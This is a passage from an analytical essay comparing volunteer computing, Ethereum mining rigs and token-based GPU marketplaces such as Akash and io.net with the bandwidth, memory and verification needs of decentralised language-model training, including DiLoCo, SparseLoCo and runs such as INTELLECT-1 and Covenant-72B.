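Those purchases were large enough to affect the market. The hash rate rose from 643 million MH/s in May 2021 to about 1,150 million a year later. *Green NFTs* reports that a spike in demand from November 2020 caused shortages and pushed the average price of an RX 590 from $450 to $850. Anyone assembling a similar pool for AI would presumably drive up the price of the GPUs they needed.

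### Why the rigs suited training poorly

A mining rig is a cheap frame holding several GPUs. Its builder saves money on everything Ethash doesn't need, but AI training needs most of those things.

Memory is the first problem. The usual training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, covering the parameter, its gradient and some running averages. An 8-gigabyte card therefore has room for at most 500 million parameters, and fewer once it also stores the intermediate results of the calculation. At that rate, a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would fill more than 1,300 cards, which would have to work together as one machine.

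Miners also commonly connected each card in a rig to the host computer through a single data lane, which carries about a gigabyte a second or less, compared with 16 lanes in a gaming computer. This didn't affect mining, because the card receives a short header and returns a short answer. By contrast, an H100 can exchange data with the other GPUs in its server at up to 900 gigabytes a second. The host computer was often minimal too. McDonald found that everything in a dedicated rig other than the GPUs might use only 20 watts.

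Mining rigs were connected to each other only through the internet. Long compares an ordinary connection of 100 megabytes a second with data-centre links of 200 gigabytes a second, which are 2,000 times faster. Many home connections upload at far less than 100 megabytes a second. The cards could still have done small independent jobs, such as rendering images or running models that fit on one GPU.

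### After Ethereum stopped paying

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to proof of stake, which chooses who adds the next block from among people who have deposited coins. Proof of stake needs hardly any computing, so the owners of about 20 million graphics cards lost their main way of earning money from them that day.

The cards' owners could switch to another coin within minutes. Kryptex's *EtcHash* (2026) explains that Ethereum Classic, a smaller rival, kept proof of work and uses a variant of Ethash whose table grows more slowly, so cards with 4 gigabytes of memory could keep mining it. But the smaller coins paid out far less in total than Ethereum had, and each new machine reduced the others' share, so these coins cannot have kept most of the cards profitable for long.

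Beyond that, little is documented about what happened to the cards. Blockchains don't record the hardware used for mining, and miners had no reason to report whether they sold their cards, stored them or reused them. Crypto miners supply some of the GPUs on io.net, a token-based AI marketplace that rents out GPUs, but one independent estimate put its total at only about 6,720 verified GPUs a day in early 2026. Even if all of those had once mined Ethereum, they would be only one in 3,000 of the cards. Others may have gone directly to AI companies, though few of those companies would have bought cards with so little memory.

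### Gridcoin and the cost of checking

Ethereum's nodes could check a miner's answer by repeating one guess. A protein simulation or a gradient has no such quick check, so paying for one gives people a reason to send made-up answers. Long describes the ideal solution as a proof that the machine sends with its result, and that takes little computation to produce or check compared with the work itself.

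Gridcoin, launched in 2013, relies on BOINC's projects to check participants' work and issues new coins according to the credit participants have recently earned there. This requires trusting every project to award credit honestly, the kind of trust that a network without a central authority is supposed to avoid.

Gridcoin also has no customers paying for the computing. Scientists get it for free, so the only reward is new coins, which are worth only what other people will pay for them. Since Gridcoin rewards only BOINC work, its pool can't be larger than BOINC's. BOINC lost most of its volunteers after 2014 even though Gridcoin was available the whole time, so rewards of that size evidently weren't enough to keep them.

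### Marketplaces with paying customers

Compute marketplaces try to pay hardware owners with customers' money instead of newly issued coins. Golem, funded by a 2016 token sale, and Render both started with computer graphics. Rendering is easy to divide because different machines can draw different frames of a film, and a customer can often spot a badly drawn frame by looking at it. Akash and io.net, which sell general computing and now concentrate on AI, offer better evidence of how much of the listed hardware is used by customers. According to Solana Compass' *io.net*, Render also supplies some of io.net's hardware, so adding up the networks' totals would count some cards twice.

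On Akash, server owners bid for customers' jobs. Javed's *2025 Year in Review*, from the company behind Akash, reports more than 1,000 GPUs, average use of 60 per cent, and $3.15 million of spending for 2025. Figures from the research firm Messari, reported in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, are much lower. In the first quarter of 2026, customers used an average of 84 of the 334 available GPUs, and all leases, including those for ordinary processors, brought in $253,250. The reported percentage changes imply that about 200 of 790 GPUs were in use the previous quarter.

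Both quarters come to about 25 per cent. TokenPost gives 33.7 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, perhaps because Messari averaged daily percentages. The 60 per cent figure may describe a more favourable group of machines. Akash Network's *Prop 315* lists average use of 56 to 62 per cent for four popular GPU models while the network was paying to keep such GPUs available.

That payment is a subsidy from a community fund, which holds Akash's own tokens. Overclock Labs, the company that develops Akash, had used the fund to bring in more than 1,100 high-end GPUs. As the contracts ran out in early 2026, it asked for money to keep 120 of them for another year, at a total cost of $1.67 million. That is more than customers were paying for everything on the network, which was about $1 million a year at the first quarter's rate. Some of the customers' use may itself run on the $100 of free credit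 that Akash gives new users. Some of the subsidy may come back, as Javed's *Q4 2025 Report* mentions 1.6 million tokens of unused incentives that had returned to the fund.

The subsidy also depends on the token's price. Overclock Labs had obtained tokens to cover the $1.05 million rental of 32 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. By the time it had sold the tokens, a fall in their price had left only about $638,000 for the rental. Its new request included a 20 per cent margin against further falls.

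Javed announced in *Q1 2026 Report* that customers had spent more than $5 million on Akash since the network began. Bitcoin miners earn that much in about six hours at early December 2026 prices. Akash had 58 active providers in the first quarter, mostly data-centre operators rather than households, and began testing a scheme for home GPUs only in 2026.

### io.net's listed and working GPUs

io.net advertises a much bigger pool. Own Your Mind's *io.net*, a critical review from 2026, counted 327,000 registered GPUs but only about 6,720 that passed the network's checks each day, or 2 per cent. Passing a check doesn't mean that a customer is renting the machine.

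io.net said in October 2026 that it had delivered more than 34 million compute hours. If each is an hour on one GPU, the network has had about 1,200 GPUs at work on average since its launch in June 2023. The company also reported 7.1 million hours for January 2025 alone, equivalent to about 9,500 GPUs running nonstop and a fifth of the total to date. No outside auditor has checked either figure.

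It is harder to tell how much customers pay. Solana Compass cites a later Own Your Mind review, from June 2026, that put customers' purchases on the blockchain at roughly 3 per cent of what suppliers received. Newly issued tokens covered most of the rest. But a company press release from the same month, *io.net to burn up to 12m tokens as network closes 8m deal*, described an $8 million contract worth about $650,000 a month. If that were 3 per cent of suppliers' pay, suppliers would be earning almost $22 million a month, more than half the market value of all the io.net tokens in circulation. The two figures must cover different periods or different kinds of payment.

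io.net has itself acknowledged that its early rewards had little to do with demand. *The Incentive Dynamic Engine (IDE)*, its plan for a new system, explains that the old one issued tokens on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone was using the GPUs. When the token's price fell, suppliers' income fell with it and they had reason to leave. The new system, launched in June 2026, sets their pay in dollars and tracks a sustainability ratio:

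ψ = revenue from customers ÷ pay owed to suppliers

When ψ is below 1, the network makes up the difference mainly from its reserve of tokens. If the 3 per cent estimate is right, ψ was about 0.03, and tokens covered 97 cents of every dollar. Fixing suppliers' pay in dollars protects them from a fall in the token's price while the reserve lasts, but a lower price uses up the reserve faster.

| Network and period | Hardware offered | Hardware in use | Customers' payments | Token subsidy |
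|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridcoin, 2026 | at most BOINC's 130,853 devices | all on unpaid science | none | the whole reward |
| Akash, last quarter of 2025 | about 790 GPUs | about 200 | $460,510 | contracts for high-end GPUs |
| Akash, first quarter of 2026 | 334 GPUs | 84 | $253,250 | $1.67 million budget for 120 GPUs for a year |
| io.net, 2026 | 327,000 GPUs registered, 6,720 verified daily | about 1,200 on average since 2023 | disputed; perhaps 3 per cent of suppliers' pay | perhaps 97 per cent of suppliers' pay |

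### Fake GPUs and the remedies

Before io.net launched its token in June 2024, it promised future rewards to people who connected GPUs, which made it profitable to claim GPUs that didn't exist. IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, a Q&A from that period, mentions an incident with fake workers and describes sending machines fast, heavy jobs to expose the fakes.

The problem of fake GPUs grew much larger in April 2024. In The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, Ahmad Shadid, then io.net's chief executive, reported a spike of about 1.8 million fake GPUs trying to connect. While the company was working to block them, attackers used leaked user credentials on 25 April to change the details of listed machines. After the company tightened its security, active connections fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000.

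This drop probably overstates the number of fake machines, though Solana Compass uses it as a measure of them. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) explains that owners had to restart and update their software before they could reconnect, so the missing connections included real GPUs. But the network's verified total was still below 10,000 two years later, which suggests that most of the 600,000 were never usable hardware.

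io.net now tests each machine every hour to confirm that the chip is real and as fast as its owner claims. The test loads the machine for about 15 minutes, a quarter of the time. Suppliers must also deposit tokens, and the network can take part of the deposit if they fake their hardware or serve customers badly.

A deposit reduces the amount of checking that a network needs. Suppose a job pays *w* and costs an honest supplier *c* to run, and the network rechecks a share *p* of all jobs. A cheat who sends back rubbish at no cost keeps the payment if nobody checks, and otherwise loses both the payment and a deposit *S*. Honest work is more profitable when

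*p* > *c* ÷ (*w* + *S*)

For a job that pays $10 and costs $9 to run, the network would have to recheck 90 per cent of the work if it took no deposit, but only 9 per cent if it took a deposit of $90.

io.net requires 16,000 tokens for a server with eight H100s. At 11.4 cents a token, the price in Own Your Mind's review, that is about $1,800. Akash budgeted $1.50 an hour for an H100, so the deposit equals about six days' rent for the server. Rechecking one hour of work in 150 would be enough to deter cheating, provided that a check always caught it and the supplier lost the whole deposit.

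Cheating is hard to catch. The hourly test shows that a GPU exists, but not whether it ran a customer's job correctly. Comparing results between machines runs into the same rounding differences as at BOINC, and here honest suppliers could lose their deposits because of them. Bittensor, another token network, instead scores the training updates that participants send in.

io.net also offers machines whose processors encrypt data while they work on it and produce a signed proof of which program is running. This comes closest to the cheap proof that Long wants, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the proof requires data-centre chips that few people own. The deposits and hourly tests also discourage small suppliers. Solana Compass considers io.net a poor fit for a casual gaming PC, the kind of machine that provided most of Folding@home's surge.

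## Communication needs of independent work units and of neural network training

At their peak, Ethereum's miners owned enough GPUs to do the arithmetic of a frontier training run in a few months. But those GPUs never had to exchange results, whereas machines training a neural network together must do so constantly. Training also needs far more memory than mining, is disrupted more when machines drop out, and produces results that are harder to check. The volume of data that the machines must exchange is the hardest of these problems to get around.

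### Steps that must run in order

SETI@home's server could send out its work units in any order. Bitcoin miners have to switch to a new header whenever someone finds a block, but they lose no progress, since every guess has the same chance of success as the one before.

Each training update has to wait for the one before, so a delay in every update lengthens the run. In a run of 235,000 updates, like DeepSeek-V3's, an extra second per update adds 2.7 days, and an extra minute adds more than five months.

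Updates over the internet take much longer than distance alone would explain, because the machines have to exchange so much data. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) assumes that a message between home computers takes 20 to 250 milliseconds to arrive. Even a delay of 250 milliseconds on every update would add only 16 hours.

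### Computation per byte

Different kinds of work can be compared by how much computation they require for each byte a machine sends or receives, measured in FLOP per byte. A machine can stay busy only if this figure is at least as high as its processing speed divided by its connection speed. Anderson and Fedak's *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* gives the example of a computer that does a billion operations a second and has a one megabit per second (Mbps) connection. It needs work that requires at least 8,000 FLOP per byte. Below that, the processor spends part of its time waiting for data.

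SETI@home was far above the break-even point. A work unit held half a megabyte of samples, which grew to about 0.7 megabytes when the server encoded them as text. According to Korpela and colleagues, the median work unit took 7,746 seconds of processor time on a Windows CPU. Anderson's 2018 averages imply about 2.9 billion operations per second for each processor core, so the work unit needed roughly

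7,746 × 2.9 × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^13 FLOP

Dividing by 0.7 million bytes gives about 3 × 10^7 FLOP per byte. Anderson and Fedak cite an older estimate that SETI@home processed 25 kilobytes per hour on a computer doing a billion operations a second, which works out to 1.4 × 10^8 operations per byte.

A Bitcoin miner needs even less data. The block header is 80 bytes long, and an Antminer S21 XP makes 1.6 × 10^17 guesses in the ten minutes that a block takes on average. Even if it exchanged 100 kilobytes with its pool in that time, which is a generous allowance, it would make more than a trillion guesses per byte. Each guess takes many simple operations, though not floating-point ones, so mining clearly needs the least data per operation of these workloads.

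For training, suppose that 10,000 nodes each hold a copy of DeepSeek-V3 and share the work by plain data parallelism. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are therefore active for any one token. At six operations per active parameter per token, a batch of 63 million tokens takes

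6 × 37 × 10^9 × 63 × 10^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

or 1.4 × 10^15 for each node. Different tokens use different experts, so the gradient still covers all 671 billion parameters. Each node sends its own gradient and receives the average, at four bytes per parameter:

2 × 671 × 10^9 × 4 ≈ 5.4 × 10^12 bytes

The result is about 260 FLOP per byte, or roughly 100,000 times less computation per byte than SETI@home. Newer models don't improve the ratio. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), trained in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens.

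| Work done by one machine | Computation | Data sent and received | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining for ten minutes | 1.6 × 10^17 guesses | under 100 KB | over 10^12 (guesses) |
| SETI@home, one hour, older estimate | 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP | 25 KB | 1.4 × 10^8 |
| SETI@home, one work unit on a CPU | 2.2 × 10^13 FLOP | 0.7 MB | 3 × 10^7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one update, 10,000 nodes | 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP | 5.4 TB | 260 |
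| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one update, 10,000 nodes | 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP | 12.8 TB | 220 |

Faster chips make the problem worse, because they finish their share sooner and then sit idle. An H100 running at 30 per cent of its 8-bit peak does 6 × 10^14 operations a second. On a home connection that uploads at 60 Mbps, or 7.5 megabytes a second, the work must involve 8 × 10^7 FLOP per byte to keep the chip busy. Even the SETI@home work unit in the table would keep it busy less than half the time. Plain data parallelism falls short of the required ratio by a factor of about 300,000.

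### The 5,000-year calculation

Epoch AI expressed the same problem in time. It took 60 Mbps as a typical home upload speed, assumed 32 bits per parameter and counted the gradient twice, once going out and once coming back:

2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds

The exchange for each update would take about eight days, so the exchanges alone would take more than 5,000 years over 235,000 updates. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which trained on 33 trillion tokens, gives about 20 days per update and 19,000 years in total.

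Even if downloads took no time and the nodes sent 16-bit numbers, the DeepSeek-V3 run would still take over 1,300 years. For the run to finish in 100 days, each node would have to exchange about 146 gigabytes per second, nearly 20,000 times what the home connection can carry. Epoch AI calculated that nodes with such connections could exchange gradients within ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

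In the hypothetical pool of 10,000 nodes, an H100 would finish its share of each batch in 2.3 seconds and then wait eight days. A single H100 with enough memory for the model could process the whole batch in six and a half hours without exchanging gradients. It would complete the run in about 174 years, some 30 times faster than the pool.

### Why more machines and bigger batches don't help

Doubling the number of nodes halves the computing each one has to do, but every node still sends a gradient for the whole model. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, give a formula for the case in which nodes compute and communicate at the same time. The number of updates per second is the smaller of two quantities:

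- the training examples that all nodes together can process per second, divided by the batch size
- the rate at which the slowest node can exchange gradient entries, divided by the number of parameters

Adding nodes increases a network's total computing power but not the speed at which nodes exchange data, which is what limits neural network training over home connections. Adding a node with an unusually slow connection lowers that speed.

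A central server like SETI@home's would add a bottleneck, since with 10,000 nodes it would have to receive about 27 petabytes of gradients for every update. The nodes can instead divide the averaging among themselves, each collecting one slice of the gradient from all the others. This removes the bottleneck, but each node still has to move about as much data as before.

Larger batches would help because each node would do more computing between exchanges. The gradient stays the same size, so a batch ten times as large means ten times as many FLOP per byte. Matching the SETI@home work unit this way would take batches of almost 8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the whole run would consist of two updates, and the model would learn almost nothing.

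The useful batch size has a limit because a gradient is an estimate. Developers use a batch as a sample of text to estimate which corrections would improve the model's predictions over all text. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate, but once the noise hardly matters, adding more text barely improves the update and leaves less text for later updates. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) defines the critical batch size as the threshold above which larger batches make the final model significantly worse.

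A formula for this threshold appears in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which takes it from earlier measurements. For a run on *D* tokens,

critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens

The formula gives a limit of about 35 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and 52 million for V4-Pro. Both models were trained with maximum batches about 1.8 times as large, so the formula probably underestimates the limit somewhat, at least for models of this kind. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* similarly found that batches of 2 million tokens did almost no harm in runs on 10.4 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a limit of 1.2 million. Even a tenfold error would matter little, however, because the shortfall is a factor of 100,000.

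The formula also implies that doubling the amount of text increases the critical batch size by only 39 per cent, so the number of updates has to grow by about 44 per cent. Training therefore becomes more sequential as it scales up, while a volunteer project that doubles its data has twice as many independent work units.

All of this assumes that nodes exchange complete gradients at every update. Low-communication training instead lets nodes train alone for many steps and compress what they send.

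### Memory

Most home computers have too little memory to take part in plain data parallelism, even with a perfect connection. SETI@home used about 32 megabytes of memory, 4 per cent of what the average host had in 2006. Training DeepSeek-V3 at the usual 16 bytes per parameter takes 10.7 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 134 H100s before counting intermediate results. Each node in the 10,000-node example would therefore have to be a small data centre.

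Developers can split a model's parameters among several machines, but the machines then depend on each other during every update as well as between updates.

Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, argued that small devices are less of an obstacle than they seem, because most layers of even large models fit on a consumer GPU. His example is Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, in which one layer takes up about 2 gigabytes. That is enough memory to run the layer, but training it takes about 14 gigabytes, at 16 bytes per parameter. A good gaming card has that much memory, but the 8-gigabyte cards common in Ethereum mining don't.

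### Pipeline parallelism and the square-cube argument

Splitting a model by layers is called pipeline parallelism. The first machine runs a group of tokens through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second machine, which does the same with the next layers. The last machine compares the predictions with the actual text. Corrections then pass through the machines in reverse order, and each machine computes the gradient for its own layers. To keep every machine busy, the batch goes through in many small groups, one behind another.

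The machines now send activations instead of a gradient for the whole model, which can be much less data. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, showed that the advantage grows with the size of the model. In their simplified pipeline, each stage multiplies two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers and passes on the result. The multiplication takes about 2*n*^3 operations, while the result contains only *n*^2 numbers. A stage therefore does about 2,000 operations for every number it sends when *n* is 1,000, and 4,000 when *n* is 2,000. The name "square-cube law" comes from the two exponents.

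In a real language model, the relevant size is the width, the number of values that represent each token between layers. Doubling the width doubles the activations a machine sends per token, but it quadruples most of the computing, because a layer's parameters connect every incoming value with every outgoing value. A machine running a wider model therefore does more computing per byte it sends.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers of about 875 million parameters each and a width of 8,192. If each machine trains one layer, it does about 5.3 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per token. For each token, it receives and sends activations, then receives and sends gradients, making four transfers of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, the machine moves about 66 kilobytes per token and does about 80,000 FLOP per byte. That is about 300 times as much computation per byte as DeepSeek-V3 under plain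 data parallelism, but only 1/400 as much as the SETI@home work unit.

With 10,000 machines, each layer would be shared by 125 of them. Those 125 would process different text and average their gradients for that layer only. The table compares this arrangement with plain data parallelism for a model like Llama 3 70B, using DeepSeek-V3's batch size and number of updates and the same 60 Mbps connections. It counts only the time spent moving data.

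| Arrangement of 10,000 machines | Activations, per update | Gradients, per update | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine holds the whole model | none | 21 hours | 560 years |
| Every machine holds one layer | 73 minutes | 16 minutes | 40 years |

Adding machines helps here, up to a point. With twice as many machines, each would handle half as many tokens, which would halve the time for activations. The time for gradients would stay the same, so adding machines alone could never shorten the run to less than about seven years. Compression could reduce both times.

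Long and Ryabinin and colleagues are right to draw optimistic conclusions from the square-cube law for wide models on machines with enough memory, but the law helps a pool of small machines less than it seems to. A layer twice as wide needs four times the memory, so a card with 24 gigabytes could train a layer only about 30 per cent wider than Llama's. For wider layers, several machines have to share a layer and exchange data within it, which is much more demanding. Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that sharing layers this way over 500 Mbps connections would become practical only at widths above 65,536.

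Mixture-of-experts models pose a similar problem. A layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 26 billion parameters on average and would need about 420 gigabytes to train, so small machines would have to divide up its experts. Each token would then travel to several machines in every layer. A single expert has about 66 million parameters. A machine running one would do only about 7,000 FLOP for each byte of activations it moved, less than a tenth of the figure for a whole Llama layer.

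The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training in DeepSeek's own data centre, where links of 50 gigabytes a second joined the servers. Even at that speed, moving tokens between experts took about as long as the computing itself. The engineers hid the delay by transferring one group of tokens while computing on another, and they let each token go to at most four servers. A home connection of 60 Mbps is more than 6,000 times slower than those links, and scheduling could not hide a delay of that size.

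### Slow and missing machines

When a SETI@home host was switched off, the project lost only the work that host would have done. In Anderson and Fedak's February 2006 measurements, the average computer ran BOINC 81 per cent of the time, and its owner's settings allowed it to work for 84 per cent of that time, so it was available about 68 per cent of the time and the project lost about 32 per cent of its potential capacity.

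The same computers would work very poorly as a pipeline, because one missing machine would hold up the rest. If eight of them each held part of a model, with no spares, and their owners kept independent hours, all eight would be available at once less than 5 per cent of the time.

Failures also become routine in a large pool. Ryabinin and Gusev expected 5 to 20 per cent of volunteers' computers to fail at least once a day, which in a pool of 10,000 means a failure every one to three minutes. In experiments with several hundred volunteers, Diskin and colleagues found that at least one participant had network trouble in most updates. Without precautions, a round of averaging that included everyone would fail more often than not. They add that in systems that wait for every node, a single participant with a slow connection can slow training by orders of magnitude.

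Replacing a lost machine is also slow in neural network training. A new SETI@home host needed the program and a 0.7-megabyte work unit, but a new node in the DeepSeek-V3 example would need the current parameters and the running averages that the training method keeps for each of them, about 8 terabytes in all. At 60 Mbps, the download would take 12 days, and the other nodes would have updated the parameters by the time it finished.

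Missing machines are easier to handle than slow connections. A gradient is an average over a sample of text, so the average from 9,900 nodes is almost as good as the average from 10,000, provided the system doesn't wait for the missing hundred. Diskin and colleagues therefore let each participant contribute at its own pace until the group had processed enough examples for an update. They also averaged gradients in small groups, so that one failure affected only a few participants. In a pipeline, Ryabinin and colleagues had several machines hold the same layers and sent work to whichever was available, so training could continue as long as each set of layers had at least one working machine. Epoch AI expects this kind of engineering to keep unreliable machines from limiting the scale of training, though it will take a lot of work.

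### Checking a gradient

Gradients have no quick check, whereas a single hash is enough to check Bitcoin work. The only general method is to repeat the calculation and compare the results. Rounding can make correct results differ between machines, which complicates the comparison, as it did at SETI@home. SETI@home had only short lists of detections to compare, while each gradient in the DeepSeek-V3 example is 2.7 terabytes.

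Training also leaves little time for checking. BOINC could wait weeks for a second host to confirm a result because nothing else depended on it. A false SETI@home detection, for example, sat in a database until somebody examined it. In training, the system must accept or reject each gradient before the next update can begin, and any false gradient that it accepts immediately changes the parameters that every node uses next.

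Simple averaging gives no protection against a saboteur. If 10,000 nodes contribute equally, one can multiply its false gradient by 10,000 and shift the average as much as if every node had sent the original false gradient. The system can limit the size of each contribution or discard outliers, but a careful saboteur can stay within those limits. Spot checks backed by deposits can deter people who want payment, but may not stop someone willing to lose money to damage the model. Long's case for training with strangers' machines left the question of how to verify their work to later essays.

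### AI work that resembles work units

Some of the work of developing a model doesn't require machines to exchange gradients, and a scattered pool could do much of it the way BOINC's hosts do theirs.

Reinforcement learning is the most important example. In this later stage of training, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developers update the model to make the better answers more likely. Machines can write answers independently of each other, but they need new copies of the model as it improves. According to Epoch AI, developers can let the machines use a copy that is two to five updates old, so that writing and training happen at the same time.

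How well this suits a pool depends on how much text a machine generates between model downloads. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and downloading the model takes two bytes per parameter at 16 bits, so for a model without separate experts, the FLOP per byte roughly equal the number of tokens generated per download. A machine that generated a million tokens with each copy would do about a million FLOP per byte, thousands of times more than in plain data parallelism. The download can still take too long. A model with 32 billion parameters is 64 gigabytes, which would take nearly two and a half hours to download at 60 Mbps. If the central machines updated the model every few minutes, a home computer's copy would always be out of date.

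A pool could take on a substantial share of the work. In INTELLECT-2, a training run conducted over the internet, generating answers used four times as much computing as the training itself, according to Epoch AI. Answers are also easier to check than gradients when the task has a definite solution, as in mathematics, though a correct answer doesn't prove that the right model produced it. Ryabinin and Gusev describe similar work for the chess program Leela Chess Zero, in which volunteers' computers played huge numbers of games against themselves while a single central server trained the neural network on the results.

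Making synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another, is even closer to a classic volunteer project. The model that generates the text doesn't change, so each machine can download it once and use it for weeks. The main restriction is memory. If the model is too big for one machine, several have to run it together as a pipeline, as they did in SYNTHETIC-2, a data-generation project by the company Prime Intellect.

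Evaluation, in which developers test a finished model on a set of questions, splits just as easily because each question is independent. But it needs much less computing than training, so a pool would save a developer little. The developer would also have to give strangers the model's parameters, as with synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Companies that keep their models secret would probably not agree to this, though it is no obstacle for models that anyone can already download.

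Hyperparameter search can also be split into independent training runs. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the batch size or the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers often find good values by training many small models with different settings. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, for example, reports tests of a range of learning rates at each of four batch sizes. Each combination was a separate run that needed nothing from the others. Volunteers have done comparable work in MLC@Home, a BOINC-style project that trained many small, unconnected models. Diskin and colleagues contrast this with training one large model.

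Each trial has to fit on one machine, or on a few with fast links, so a scattered pool can test settings only on fairly small models. Searches that use early results to choose later trials must also run some steps in order, though far fewer than training requires. A good search can make a large training run cheaper and more likely to succeed, but that run still needs machines that can exchange gradients.

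## Training runs over the internet as tests of the comparison

Since 2021, several groups have trained language models on machines connected only by the internet. These runs are more direct evidence about pooled AI training than protein folding or Bitcoin mining. The largest to finish, Covenant-72B, used nearly as much computation as SETI@home did in its lifetime. It had at most 20 contributors at a time, each with a server containing eight data-centre GPUs.

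### Local steps and outer updates

Plain data parallelism fails over home connections because the nodes must exchange complete gradients at every update. DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. A round of training goes like this:

1. Every node starts with the same parameters, *θ*.
2. Each node trains its copy alone for *H* steps, called inner steps, on its own share of the text. It ends with slightly different parameters, *θ_r*.
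3. Each node computes the difference *Δ_r* = *θ* − *θ_r*, known as a pseudo-gradient because it takes the place of the gradient.
4. The nodes exchange these differences and average them.
5. Every node uses the average to update *θ*, and the next round starts from there.

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, write the last step, the outer update, as

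new *m* = *β* × old *m* + average *Δ*

new *θ* = old *θ* − *α* × (average *Δ* + *β* × new *m*)

*α* sets the size of the update. The momentum, *m*, is a sum of earlier averages in which older ones count for less, and it keeps the parameters moving in directions that recur from round to round. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the new parameters are the average of all the nodes' copies.

According to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues let nodes take up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. For the DeepSeek-V3 example, that would cut communication time over home connections from more than 5,000 years to a little over ten. This is still far too long, so developers also reduce the amount of data in each exchange.

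### Compressing the exchange

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a method that Sarfi and colleagues developed from DiLoCo. Each peer divides its pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each chunk. It rounds each of these to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits, and adds the value's position in the chunk, which takes 12 bits because 4,096 is 2^12. One chunk then needs

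64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a reduction of 146 times. Covenant's peers also exchanged data only once every 30 steps, so each peer uploaded about 4,400 times less than it would have in plain data parallelism with 32-bit numbers.

Each peer keeps the other 4,032 values in a private record of what it has not yet sent. At the next exchange, it multiplies the record by 0.95, adds the new pseudo-gradient, picks the 64 largest totals in each chunk and subtracts what it sends. The total for a parameter that needs a small but steady correction therefore grows, up to 20 times one round's change, until it is big enough to send.

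Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods by training a model with 512 million parameters on eight nodes. The loss measures how badly the finished model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

| Method | Loss | Sent per exchange | Exchanges | Total sent per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo, 15 inner steps | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
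| SparseLoCo, 1 value in 32 | 2.70 | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 1 value in 128 | 2.79 | 5.45 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

At its better setting, SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training while sending about 900 times less data. It also beat DiLoCo, which sent 30 times as much. Sarfi and colleagues think the record of unsent values serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum, because it also carries earlier rounds' corrections forward. The largest model they tested had 2 billion parameters, so Covenant-72B used the method at a much larger scale.

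With Covenant's settings, a node training DeepSeek-V3 over a 60 Mbps home connection would take 41 minutes to upload each message, or about 220 days over the whole run. It would still need 10.7 terabytes of memory for the model, because neither method reduces the memory a node needs.

### Runs with approved participants

In 2021, Diskin and colleagues had volunteers train a model together on consumer hardware. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that the run took 22 days and would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100 GPUs, so the volunteers' machines together were about as fast as 30 V100s. Every machine held the whole model. The organisers approved the participants in advance and assumed their gradients were correct.

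In 2024, Prime Intellect used DiLoCo at a much larger scale to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The run used up to 14 approved nodes with eight H100s each. The nodes trained separately for 100 steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, then spent an average of 8.3 minutes exchanging 8-bit pseudo-gradients, so they were computing about 82 per cent of the time.

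Nous Research followed with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that a group of approved participants trained on 1.2 trillion tokens over its Psyche network. The run took about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but the model's first published version scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research announced that it would move "from provability to performance" and run several smaller experiments in parallel, mainly to find a better mix of training text. The low score may therefore be due more to the training recipe than to the internet connections.

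### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI opened its training run to anyone with suitable hardware. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each peer held a full copy of the model, which takes about 1.15 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, so the team expected each to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips.

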